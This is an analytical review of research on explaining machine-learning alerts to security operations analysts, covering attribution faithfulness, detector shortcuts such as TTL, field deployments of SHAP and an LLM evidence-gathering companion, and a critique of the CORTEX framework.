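It's also doubtful that DeepLIFT would come first on other detectors. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) compared eight methods on security models, and integrated gradients had the highest faithfulness, at 0.78, while SHAP scored 0.17. SHAP came first in the neural-network tests by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, where integrated gradients beat DeepLIFT under the standard settings and lost to it under the protocol-aware ones. These studies used different models, data and versions of the faithfulness measure, so they don't contradict each other. But a security team can't look up which method will be faithful on its own detector and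 has to run the test there.

### Explaining a chain of system events

Attributions can also point to specific events, which are more concrete leads for an analyst than measurements. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that works on a provenance graph. Its nodes include processes, files and network addresses, and each edge is a timestamped event between two nodes, such as a process reading a file. For each new event, a neural network predicts the event's type from the history of the two nodes. A bad prediction means the event was unusual, and KAIROS raises an alert when enough unusual events build up around the same nodes over successive 15-minute windows.

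PROVEX takes up to 25 of the most unusual events in each window and up to 20 suspicious nodes, then runs three programs that search for the edges the detector depended on. GraphMask looks for a small set of edges that reproduces the detector's response, and GNNExplainer does a similar search around single events. Dhanuka and Rastogi added the third program because they saw the usual programs pick different edges when their starting point changed slightly. The third program learns a range of weights for each edge, which could show an analyst which edges are tentative, but PROVEX doesn't yet report that range.

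Dhanuka and Rastogi tested the system on one attack on one machine, recorded in a 2018 exercise by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The intruder made a web server start a command shell, which wrote a file and contacted an outside address. Removing the edges that GNNExplainer selected lowered the detector's output probability by 0.82 (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those edges lowered it by 0.15 (sufficiency). A low sufficiency value is good here, although elsewhere in the paper they describe high values as good.

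The removal test is easier to interpret. Deleting the edge from the web server to the shell reduced the anomaly score by 78% and cancelled the alert. Deleting the file write reduced the score by 52%, and deleting the outside connection reduced it by 41%. Each of these deletions alone also cancelled the alert. Deleting edges rated unimportant in the explanation changed the score by 3% or less.

The three large drops add up to 171%, so they can't be separate shares of the score. Each of the three events was necessary for the alert, and an analyst could not have learned that from a list that divided the score among them.

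This is good evidence that the explanation described the detector in this case, but it comes from a single incident, and no analysts took part in a formal study. The delay seems acceptable, since explanations took three to five seconds per event, and about 30 seconds in one slow case, which is short compared with the time analysts spend on a serious alert.

### Ten interviews

Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. They showed each person a Suricata alert for a network scan and a similar alert from a neural network. The neural network alert came in three versions, one without an explanation, one with LIME and one with SHAP. The LIME and SHAP tables each listed three features, and the interviewees also got a summary of the training data and a written account of how the features might have mattered.

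The interviewees liked seeing the influence of features they had previously ignored. One said that LIME and SHAP showed features "I never would have thought of checking" and that starting with the most important ones sped up the work. As a group, though, they didn't think the machine-learning alert saved time compared with the signature alert. They thought it required more knowledge and didn't explain enough to support a decision, and they couldn't see how to influence future predictions. Many wanted to understand the model as a whole. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details from analysts.

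The SHAP table itself probably contained a misleading feature. Its second entry was a "time to live" (TTL) of 254, with a SHAP value of 0.14. TTL is a counter that the sender's operating system sets to a fixed number, often 64, 128 or 255, and that drops by one at each step across the network. A TTL of 254 would fit a machine that starts at 255 and is one step away.

Eriksson and Grov trained their detector on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) explains that in a version of this collection, different machines generated the benign and the attack traffic. A detector can therefore use TTL to recognise the machine without learning anything about attacks. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann had already studied UNSW-NB15 and similar collections in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2021), and warned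 that some features predict attacks unrealistically well and should be left out of training.

Eriksson and Grov don't report that any interviewee questioned the TTL value. The interviews were about what analysts want from an alert and didn't ask them to find faults in the detector, so this doesn't count as a failure on their part. But a feature nobody would have thought to check may be a new insight or a quirk of the training data, and an analyst can't tell which from a list of three features.

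The table's heading also gives a sum of 8.2. If that is the total for all features, the three shown, which sum to 0.41, account for 5% of it.

### Catching a detector's shortcuts

In another project, described in *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), researchers did find detectors relying on TTL. They generated normal use of a web service and password-guessing attacks on a campus network, then trained four kinds of model to distinguish the attacks from normal use. All four had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on the campus data but only 0.56 to 0.66 on traffic from commercial clouds.

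LIME and SHAP ranked TTL first in all 100 explanations the researchers sampled. Another tool, Trustee, approximates a whole model with a decision tree, and for all four models the tree's first split was on whether TTL was 63 or less. The researchers traced this to the layout of the campus network, which gave the same TTL to almost every machine that sent normal traffic. The models had learned to treat traffic with other values as attacks, so most of their errors in the cloud were false alarms.

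The repair took two attempts. The researchers first collected new data from a wider mix of machines, but the models switched to another shortcut, the server's stated receive limit at the start of a connection. F1 in the cloud rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78. For the third collection, the researchers changed the attack tool to open a new connection for every guess and made the normal traffic more varied. F1 then reached 0.92 to 0.95, and LIME and SHAP showed no other obvious shortcuts. Deleting TTL from the original data and retraining worked less well, with scores between 0.55 and 0.87.

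Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend explanation methods for this purpose. They built an Android malware detector using harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When the malware also came from Google Play, the detector caught 85% of it, down from 96%.

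Attributions succeeded in these cases, but they depended on resources that a Tier 1 analyst doesn't have. The campus researchers could look at 100 explanations together, inspect the network that had produced the training data, and test the models on traffic from elsewhere. Even then, they called the LIME and SHAP results "necessary but not sufficient" for concluding that the models had learned a shortcut. The people who maintain the detector benefit directly, and analysts benefit later, when they have fewer false alarms to close.

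### Faithful explanations of wrong alerts

For triage, supporters rely mainly on explanations that agree with analysts and score well on faithfulness. Kalakoti and colleagues treat agreement with the analysts' five features as validation, but it measures plausibility. A program that ignored the detector and always printed those five features would get a perfect rank accuracy. Agreement is informative only after a separate test has shown that the explanation is faithful. It then suggests that the detector and the analysts use similar features.

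DeepLIFT at TalTech did fairly well on both, but some of the agreement may be circular. The similarity score and the outlier mark come from a clustering program that the SOC had used since 2021, and the people who labelled the alerts may have relied on them too.

Bhusal and colleagues saw an expert misuse agreement. They showed a malware specialist with over ten years' experience eight ranked lists for a detector of malicious PDF files. The specialist would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. If the detector had relied on an artefact, the specialist would have discarded the lists that revealed it.

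A faithfulness test avoids this problem because it compares the explanation with the detector's output. But the test doesn't use the alert's correct label, so an explanation can get a perfect score when the detector is wrong. Dhanuka and Rastogi found such cases in the period after the attack, when KAIROS flagged harmless but rare events, such as a maintenance process doing something atypical. The explanations correctly highlighted what was unusual, and they concede that such an explanation "might justify a false positive". They argue that it could still help, because an analyst who sees that the alert is based on an odd maintenance event may recognise the mistake.

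Whether an analyst catches a detector's mistake depends on why the detector went wrong. If it flags a login because of its TTL, an analyst who knows the network may well reject the reason. If it flags the nightly backup because of the size, the hour and the new destination, those are the signs she would expect of a theft. A faithful list of these reasons is accurate but supports the wrong verdict, and she needs the backup schedule to correct it.

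Checked attributions should therefore help most with detectors that make mistakes for reasons that look strange. None of these studies measured how often detectors make such mistakes. The 14 false alarms at TalTech would have been a good place to start, but Kalakoti and colleagues did not ask analysts to judge alerts with the explanations available.

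## The view that triage needs evidence about the event, not the model

Some researchers conclude that explaining the detector is the wrong goal for triage, because even a faithful list of its reasons leaves out facts such as the backup schedule. The analyst has to decide whether something bad happened, and may not need the detector's reasoning if logs, ownership records and past cases can answer that directly. Most of the support for this view comes from two field studies. In one, analysts rarely opened SHAP explanations. In the other, they reused most of what an AI tool had gathered from the SOC's own systems.

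### Explaining an event and explaining a model

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, distinguished checking the model from understanding the event, based on interviews with 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022. They asked participants about four kinds of explanation: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and past flags on the same file or address. Ten participants would use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine would use them to understand the event. Five thought highlighted features or past flags would help them understand an event, since these might point to a pattern they had missed. Nobody mentioned confidence as useful for this purpose. One participant wanted information that none of the four provides, such as who was attacking, why, and which addresses to block.

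For the server alert, an explanation of the model would account for the score of 0.55, while an explanation of the event would account for the 40 gigabytes. The same fact can matter a lot for one and hardly at all for the other. SHAP may give "destination not seen in the past 30 days" a good deal of credit because most background traffic goes to familiar addresses. But the analyst is comparing theft with a backup to a new provider, and either would go to a new address. A standard measure of how well a piece of evidence E separates two hypotheses is its weight of evidence:

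log [ P(E | theft) / P(E | backup) ]

If a new destination is equally likely in a theft and a moved backup, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero, however large the feature's SHAP value is. Suppose the analyst then finds a change record that lists this address as the new backup provider's, and she expects such a record for 95% of moved backups and 1% of thefts. The ratio is then 1 to 95, which would lower a 50% probability of theft to about 1%.

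In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues used this measure to build a decision aid that gives people evidence for and against a hypothesis. In their experiments, which did not involve SOC analysts, people using it decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely to fail to use the AI's help than people who got a recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) had already proposed this kind of support, and it includes feature importance among the tools that can generate evidence.

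*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's prediction is correct. For the server alert, an analyst can do this with the change record but not with the ten features. The paper also argues that most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever the explanation. The case for event evidence is therefore strongest where an analyst can get it.

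### The Sandia deployment

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports an early field test from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A team of 11 analysts already had a classifier that labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers gave them a tool based on TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models. It charted the ten most influential features, with red bars for those pointing towards malware and green bars for those pointing away from it.

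The analysts decided which alerts to promote to "events", which get a deeper investigation. Software logged their activity for 36 days before the new explanation tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. They promoted 17 of the 2,834 alerts from the two periods. They opened an older explanation tool for 2 of the 9 events in the first period and the new one for 2 of the 8 in the second.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that it was a "false premise" to assume the model's rationale would help with triage. The team's other tools dealt with easy malware automatically, which left the analysts with hard cases where accurate detectors often gave conflicting results. Understanding one of those detectors took time, and the analysts could look at the file itself instead. The event records fit this account, since the classifier had labelled 11 of the 17 files benign and a malicious verdict from it can't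 have been the reason for promoting most of them.

The data from Nyre-Yu and colleagues can't show whether the tool improved accuracy, though they also write that it did not. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the classifier, but not whether the analysts were right. Analysts opened an explanation for only four events. They agreed with the classifier on three, and the classifier was uncertain about the fourth. No comparison group worked without the tool during the same weeks, and the published figures don't show whether explanations helped anyone dismiss the other 2,817 alerts. The rate of use is also very imprecise, because 2 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 59%. Events with an opened explanation took an average of 85 minutes to close before the change and 724 minutes after it, but the second figure averages only two events, one of which stayed open for almost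 a day.

Analysts might also have ignored the tool for more mundane reasons. The classifier's verdict appeared in their main dashboard, while the chart was in a fold-out menu in a separate file-scanning program. For one of the eight later events, nobody opened that program. The researchers held one day of training, and some analysts who missed it gave that as their reason for not using the tool. Missed training can't fully explain the low use, since analysts had rarely opened the older explanations either, but they might have used the chart more if it had been next to the verdict. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust.

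Analysts may also have skipped the explanations because they trusted the classifier. They agreed with 15 of its 16 definite verdicts on promoted events, and an earlier Sandia experiment on spam detection found a similar tendency in people outside security. If trust was the reason, low use doesn't show that the explanations were useless, and it could even be a sign of over-reliance on the classifier.

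### What the model's maintainers wanted

Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintained the classifier or supported that work. They had more reason to question its output, because they looked for wrong predictions and used them to improve the model. All three said the tool should have shown the model's confidence, and that a prediction would be difficult to evaluate without it.

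Interviewees also criticised the ten-feature list for showing only a small part of what went into each prediction. One remedy was to let users see all the features, or at least how many there were. Another was to show the total for the features pointing towards malware, the total for those pointing towards a benign file, and the net score, so that an analyst could see how close the prediction was to uncertain. In the server example, these totals would show that the unlisted features cancelled half of what the listed ones contributed.

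Some of the requests were for something closer to evidence about the event. A feature name such as "pdf text keyword view" could mean several things to someone who hadn't built the model. The chart also didn't show which part of the PDF had triggered a feature, so analysts had to open the file in another program and look for it. A link from the feature to the passage would let analysts both see what the model had responded to and judge the passage themselves.

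The interviewees were three people in one organisation, and only one is known to have worked as an analyst, so their interviews are better evidence of what maintainers need than of what analysts do. The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model, even though the analysts tended to agree with the model. If the maintainers treat the analysts' verdicts as an independent check, they could confirm the model's mistakes.

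### An AI companion that gathers evidence

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier to collect and interpret evidence about an event. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% were about commands, often what a particular command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, interprets this as a preference for evidence and context. That may be right, but analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to the SOC's systems and company policy barred them from giving it confidential data.

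*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. They complained that the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation.

Banstola and colleagues did fieldwork at a university SOC, where they built an AI companion that can search the organisation's own systems. Two doctoral students worked there as Tier 1 analysts, and the project lasted 14 months. The companion starts from a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. It runs the lookups that analysts had been doing by hand, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change the SOC's systems, and an analyst edits the report and closes the ticket.

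Other analysts could use the companion during the last four months. Banstola and colleagues studied 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

| Part of the companion's draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Content, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |

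The analysts thus kept the companion's evidence more often than its verdict, and they departed from the verdict most often when it was "uncertain". The companion gave that verdict on 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same signature, which matches web addresses typical of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university commonly set up such tunnels. The companion couldn't look this up because none of the systems it searched contained it.

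Analysts also wanted evidence they could check at a glance. The companion's first version reported its search results as text, and analysts would not rely on them even when they were correct. They used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then made the companion attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which the language model could not have made up. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of later tickets. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the companion rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The screenshots probably helped, but the researchers also changed other things, and the analysts had more time to get used to the tool.

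The effect on speed is less certain. The three main users closed their tickets in a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes. Before the deployment, the first had estimated 10 to 20 minutes per ticket by hand, the second about 15, and the third 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the time saved at 30% to 50%, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates, and they chose which tickets to give the companion.

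The companion judged seven tickets malicious that the analyst judged benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error. The alert had mentioned known malware as background, and the companion reported it as if it had been found on the machine. The other six were judgment calls, and five of them were about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a match with a malicious signature. On another ticket, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

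Banstola and colleagues take such catches as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. But nobody independently reworked the tickets, so the number of errors the analysts missed is unknown. Analysts filed 35 of the 108 drafts essentially word for word, and on 91 tickets they sent the company no further message after the initial request. This could be because the drafts were good or because analysts had stopped checking them. Managers had given access only to more experienced analysts, so novices might do worse.

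### When the search finds nothing

Gathered evidence can also mislead, because a person or program must choose what to look for. Tsegai and colleagues tested this with five ways of using a language model, GPT-4.1, to investigate alerts by searching a SIEM. The 1,247 alerts came from a recorded four-day scenario, and 225 of them belonged to an attack. Every approach wrongly dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

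Many of these mistakes followed searches that returned no records. ReAct, an approach in which the model uses each result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Some of this gap may arise because alerts with few related records are harder to judge. Still, an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing, and the models often treated it as a reason to close the alert. Four of the five approaches also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody is likely to catch a wrong dismissal later.

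The university companion is also a ReAct-style system. On 12 of its tickets, the searches failed to identify a device, a user or the content of the traffic, and the analysts supplied the missing facts by hand. In the server example, a reputation check might find nothing bad about the destination, whether it was a respectable backup provider or a machine that a thief had rented the day before.

Tsegai and colleagues got much better results by reorganising the investigation. In their design, one agent commits to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first's private reasoning, and a third decides whether the evidence is sufficient. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the other approaches did. The share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%. The system escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that belonged to the attack. The test covered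 one scenario, in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may search more thoroughly.

### When analysts need the detector's reasons

Sometimes there is little evidence apart from the detector's score. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied detectors that look for workers who misuse their legitimate access, for example by copying confidential files before leaving their jobs. These detectors are language models trained on the activity logs of workers with no recorded misuse. A worker's day gets a high score if the model predicts its log poorly. Angdembay agrees that an alert is not evidence of misconduct and that explaining a prediction error doesn't establish anyone's intent.

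But an analyst still needs to know what such a score measures. In simulated company data, it depended partly on what a worker did and partly on how hard the worker's profile was to predict, including job details and personality fields. When Angdembay recalculated the scores using only the workers' actions, the probability that an insider's day of misuse scored higher than one of the same person's ordinary days rose from 0.684 to 0.851. An analyst who didn't know that the profile affected the score could investigate someone who was merely unlike the other workers. There may be no change record to clear that person, and the only available logs may be the ones the detector already used.

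An explanation of the detector's decision also matters when someone wants to overrule it. Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues said they would compare the explanation with their own expertise to spot features the model should not be using. But some worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

The companion study can't show that analysts don't need such reasons, because the alerts it describes came from readable signatures. The tunnel tickets, for instance, named the pattern that had matched. Local knowledge was enough to close each of those fifteen tickets, but the next student who set up a tunnel would trigger the same alert. Because the tickets named the pattern, someone could write an exception for it. If a neural network kept flagging the nightly backup, the SOC would need to find out what the network was responding to before fixing the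 problem.

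## The view that explanations should fit the analyst's role and task

An analyst who closes a tunnel alert needs different information from a colleague who writes an exception for all such alerts. Some researchers therefore think an explanation should depend on who is reading it and what that person has to decide. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed SOC analysts, then proposed a detailed framework of this kind called CORTEX. The interviews reasonably suggest that analysts in different roles want different information. There is much less evidence that giving it to them improves their decisions, and several of the proposal's example explanations contain errors.

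### Earlier interviews with practitioners

Analysts were asking for context before many of them used machine learning. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Only two survey respondents used monitoring tools based on AI or machine learning. Interviewees complained that commercial tools often described an alarm in a single sentence and kept the detection logic secret.

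Analysts often lacked a simple fact about the business. One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web request, because "drop table" is also the command for deleting a database table. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to a second company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that alarms should be reliable, explainable and contextual, should support the analyst's own reasoning, and should adapt to each organisation. They also warned that most methods for explaining AI require expertise that security staff don't have.

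Mink and colleagues found that people in different jobs would use explanations differently. Developers would check whether the model had learned the intended features, analysts would decide how to follow up an alert, and vendors would show customers why a result was convincing. But only two of the 18 participants were security analysts and seven were managers, so some of what the study reports about analysts comes from people who aren't analysts.

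Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, argued that people who build models and people who use them need different explanations. In 58% of the 75 studies they classified, the explanations were meant to help users, but researchers had tested explanations with users in only 14% of cases.

### Asking analysts in each tier

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people with at least a year of SOC experience. The 15-to-20-minute survey included screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. The researchers then interviewed 24 practitioners, nine from Tier 1, eleven from Tier 2 and four from Tier 3. They showed some of the interviewees explanations that a language model had written for realistic alerts and asked how clear, useful and credible the explanations were.

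They report six findings:

1. Analysts want evidence and next steps more than an account of the model's reasoning. For example, they want to know that an email came from a known malicious domain.
2. They trust an explanation more if it draws on facts about their organisation and on past incidents.
3. Too much detail gets in the way during triage, when interviewees rarely used charts of feature contributions or fields showing the model's uncertainty.
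4. Analysts' needs vary with their role, experience and access to data.
5. Analysts think in terms of whole incidents and want to know how an alert relates to other alerts.
6. More explanation increases trust up to a point, after which it may reduce it.

The findings rest on interview quotations, without survey percentages or counts of how many interviewees agreed, so it's hard to tell whether a vivid opinion was widely shared. The findings about Tier 3 depend on four people. Rastogi and colleagues also asked participants to pass the invitation on, and acknowledge that this may have favoured people with many professional contacts.

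Some analysts did want to know why the model produced a given result. One said SHAP values increased trust because they made it possible to manipulate features and test how robust the model was. Another found that feature attributions made it easier to communicate a risk to others.

Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. Participants said this in a survey and interviews, and the researchers didn't test it by varying a detector's accuracy and observing what analysts did. One analyst reasoned that 60% accurate information could still save time almost 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong.

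This leaves out the harm done by the 40% of explanations that are wrong. If a correct explanation saved five minutes and a wrong one wasted ten, the analyst would lose a minute per alert on average (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1). A wrong explanation that led her to close an alert about a real attack would do far more harm. She would also have little chance to learn from the mistake, because closed alerts are rarely reviewed.

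If analysts really are this willing, over-reliance is a concern. An explanation can seem relevant and cite evidence but still be wrong. The interviewees who saw the example explanations could judge how credible the explanations looked, but had no incident to investigate.

### How CORTEX would build an explanation

CORTEX has four parts: a user profile, a context engine, a generator that writes layered explanations, and a way for analysts to give feedback.

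The profile records the analyst's tier, experience and access rights, so the system can give a Tier 1 analyst a short summary of the transfer and a Tier 3 analyst an explanation of how the detector scored it.

The context engine collects facts about the organisation, such as what this server normally does at night, and checks the destination against outside reports of known threats. Rastogi and colleagues suggest using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of records and gives the relevant ones to a language model. The search could find the storage team's change record, but only if someone had connected the change calendar to it. They also want the system to link related alerts so the explanation can describe a sequence of events.

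Past cases can also provide context, but they must be chosen carefully. Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues wanted similar cases from their own environment, and one suggested limiting them to the last 90 to 120 days. Another wanted to see how fifty experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts, and would follow their example. Following colleagues in this way could save a lot of time, but it would also spread their mistake if they had been wrong.

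The generator then writes a short explanation and offers more detail on request, which is called progressive disclosure. How much it shows at first depends on the alert's severity, the analyst's tier and the stage of the investigation. Interviewees said they skipped long explanations when in a hurry but wanted more detail when writing reports or doing forensic work. The same person may therefore need different explanations of the same alert on different days.

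Finally, the analyst can rate the explanation or flag a problem, and the system can learn from her response. Rastogi and colleagues also recommend recording which model produced each explanation, when, and with what settings and training data, so that someone can reproduce it.

Learning from ratings is risky because analysts may reward explanations for being plausible. The malware specialist who accepted only lists that ranked image position first would have taught the system to produce more of them, regardless of which features the detector had used.

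An explanation that fits the analyst's tier can still be awkward to use. Ndichu and colleagues list three persistent obstacles: poor integration with other tools, formats that don't match the concepts security staff work with, and delays during live investigations. CORTEX mainly addresses the format problem, but the extra searches it requires could make the delays worse.

### What each tier would see

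Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the layers with a phishing email to someone in a finance department:

| Analyst | Contents of the view |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The label "spearphishing", meaning phishing aimed at a particular person; a threat score of 91 out of 100; a sender whose domain is known to be malicious; an attachment that was automatically sandboxed (run in an isolated environment); advice to isolate the device |
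| Tier 2 | Email received at 08:32, opened at 08:34, macro run at 08:35; the device belongs to the finance team's leader; wording similar to earlier phishing emails; an unusual sequence of logins |
| Tier 3 | "92% confidence" from an unusual sender domain and "86%" from a match with the attachment's hash; an XGBoost detector trained on phishing data from 2023; two entries from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques |

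The two percentages in the Tier 3 view add up to 178%, so they can't be shares of one score. They could be separate probabilities, but then the analyst would need to know what they are probabilities of and how they lead to a score of 91. The figure for the hash is especially puzzling because a hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and an ordinary one either matches that of a known file or doesn't.

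The views also give different reasons for the alert. Tier 2 analysts read about the email's wording and the logins, while Tier 3 analysts read about the sender's domain and the attachment. All four factors may have contributed to the score, but colleagues discussing the alert would start with different explanations of it.

The gaps in the Tier 1 view matter most. It shows a recommendation to isolate a device but not whose device it is, so the analyst can't weigh the disruption isolation would cause. It also shows that a sandbox was involved but omits the macro that ran a minute after someone opened the email, so she could easily conclude that the sandbox had contained the threat.

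Recommending actions to analysts is contentious. One manager told Mink and colleagues that a general explanation is fairly safe but that recommending specific actions "tends to be risky". A wrong recommendation could make an incident worse. Another manager doubted that such advice would add much, because his SOC already had playbooks that its leaders regularly reviewed, and the tool's suggestions might conflict with them.

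### Stories that go beyond the log

To show how CORTEX would connect events, Rastogi and colleagues start from three log entries about a machine called host01:

- At 10:41:17, someone at the address 192.168.3.45 enters a wrong password for the account "admin".
- At 10:42:08, admin uses the command su to get root rights, which give full control of the machine.
- At 10:43:10, a program called netcat connects to an outside address.

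The proposed explanation describes "initial brute-force access", followed by privilege escalation and possible data theft. It maps the sequence to ATT&CK's entry for the Windows command shell.

A brute-force attack tries many passwords until one works. The log contains one failed attempt and no successful login. Someone was using the admin account 51 seconds later, but that person may already have been logged in. The first two entries fit an administrator who mistyped a password just as well as an intruder. The connection to an outside address deserves investigation either way, although the log doesn't show whether any data left the machine.

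The ATT&CK entry is also wrong, because the log comes from a Linux or similar system and ATT&CK has a separate entry for Unix shells. A Tier 2 analyst who believed the explanation could waste time looking for many failed password attempts and traces of Windows commands.

Another example adds three pieces of context to explain a single failed login: the same address tried to log in to several machines, the organisation knows that "admin" is not a valid user on host01, and outside threat reports link the attempt to a known brute-force campaign. The second is hardly context, since the log entry already contains the words "invalid user admin".

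The link to a campaign also needs evidence. Any organisation can use 192.168.3.45 on its own internal network, so finding that address in an outside report wouldn't identify this machine. The attempt might match the campaign in another way, such as its pattern of logins, but the explanation doesn't describe such a match.

The two examples contradict each other. They share the same machine, address and time, yet the user admin doesn't exist in one and gains full control 51 seconds later in the other. Rastogi and colleagues may have meant them as separate cases, and all of these errors would be easy to correct. But the errors show that added context can mislead an analyst about the event itself, whereas a feature list mainly risks misleading her about the detector. She could spot the invented brute-force attack only if the three log entries were next to the story.

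*AWARE-RG* (2026), a later framework, is designed to prevent such errors by restricting what the language model can write. It explains how attacks and faults could spread through a computer-controlled physical system, using a mapping that experts have checked and tying each explanation to evidence. Its developers haven't yet compared it with a language model without these restrictions, so it's unclear how many errors the restrictions prevent.

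### The curve of trust against detail

Rastogi and colleagues summarise their sixth finding in a graph that shows trust rising as explanations become more detailed, then falling. They divided the interviews into short statements, coded each one for the trust it expressed and the complexity of the explanation it discussed, and plotted the average trust at each level of complexity. They call the curve conceptual and label its falling part "Overload zone?", with a question mark.

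The coded statements they published don't show a fall. There are 20 statements from ten analysts, with trust scored out of 10, although the graph uses a scale from 1 to 5. The averages are:

| Complexity of the explanation | Statements | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

Each analyst appears twice, and the statement about the more complex explanation always has the higher score, so the published data alone would fit scores that keep rising with complexity. Rastogi and colleagues left out some of the data for lack of space, and the missing statements may account for the fall. The fall may also begin with explanations more complex than those they coded as high. Interviewees did say that they ignored long explanations during triage, which gives the idea of overload some support.

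It's also unclear what the levels of complexity measure. In several statements coded as high, analysts praise immediate action steps, which CORTEX puts in its shortest view. One analyst's praise for an "immediate action box" is coded as medium, while a statement coded as low is a complaint that chatbots give generic answers. The scores may therefore reflect how useful the content was rather than how much there was.

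Even a well-measured curve of this kind would show only reported trust, which can rise while decisions get worse. The brute-force story is partly unfounded, but it would probably make an analyst more confident than the three log entries would. A good explanation should make her trust the detector less when it is wrong. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recommends designing for appropriate trust instead of maximum trust.

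Explanations don't always increase trust. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 139 people for *You Know Why, but Still Rely*. Users who knew about security trusted the AI less after working with its explanations, and performance didn't improve.

### A pilot with ten alerts

Rastogi and colleagues also ran a small pilot in a simulated SOC, where analysts triaged ten alerts using either basic explanations or CORTEX's layered ones. They averaged 4.1 minutes per alert with the basic explanations and 3.3 with CORTEX. Perceived workload, measured with the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire, was 18% lower with CORTEX. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% without it.

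These results are promising but hard to interpret, because Rastogi and colleagues don't report how many people took part. The two percentages could come from as few as five analysts judging ten alerts each, with 41 matches out of 50 in one condition and 32 in the other. In a group that small, one or two people could explain the whole difference. It's also unclear whether the same analysts used both interfaces.

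The pilot does not report whether the analysts' verdicts were correct. Saving 48 seconds per alert would be a benefit if accuracy did not fall. But analysts could also save that time by accepting a persuasive summary without checking it.

The trust result doesn't fill this gap. Rastogi and colleagues want to measure calibration, but the pilot compared analysts' trust with the model's stated confidence. That confidence matches the model's actual reliability only if the model is calibrated. Suppose a detector gives each of 100 alerts a 0.90 probability of being malicious, and only 60 are. An analyst who is 90% sure of each alert matches the model's confidence but is overconfident. The pilot's measure would count a colleague who is 60% sure as a mismatch, even though she is well calibrated. If CORTEX made the model's confidence more persuasive, it could raise the match rate while making analysts'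 trust less accurate.

### The least detail for the first decision

Under CORTEX, Tier 1 analysts see the least detail, although they make the first decision and can end an investigation by closing the alert. Rastogi and colleagues argue that long explanations slow analysts down under the pressure of triage. They respond to the worry that Tier 1 analysts see too little by noting that an analyst can ask for more detail, and that colleagues in the higher tiers see a fuller view once she escalates the alert.

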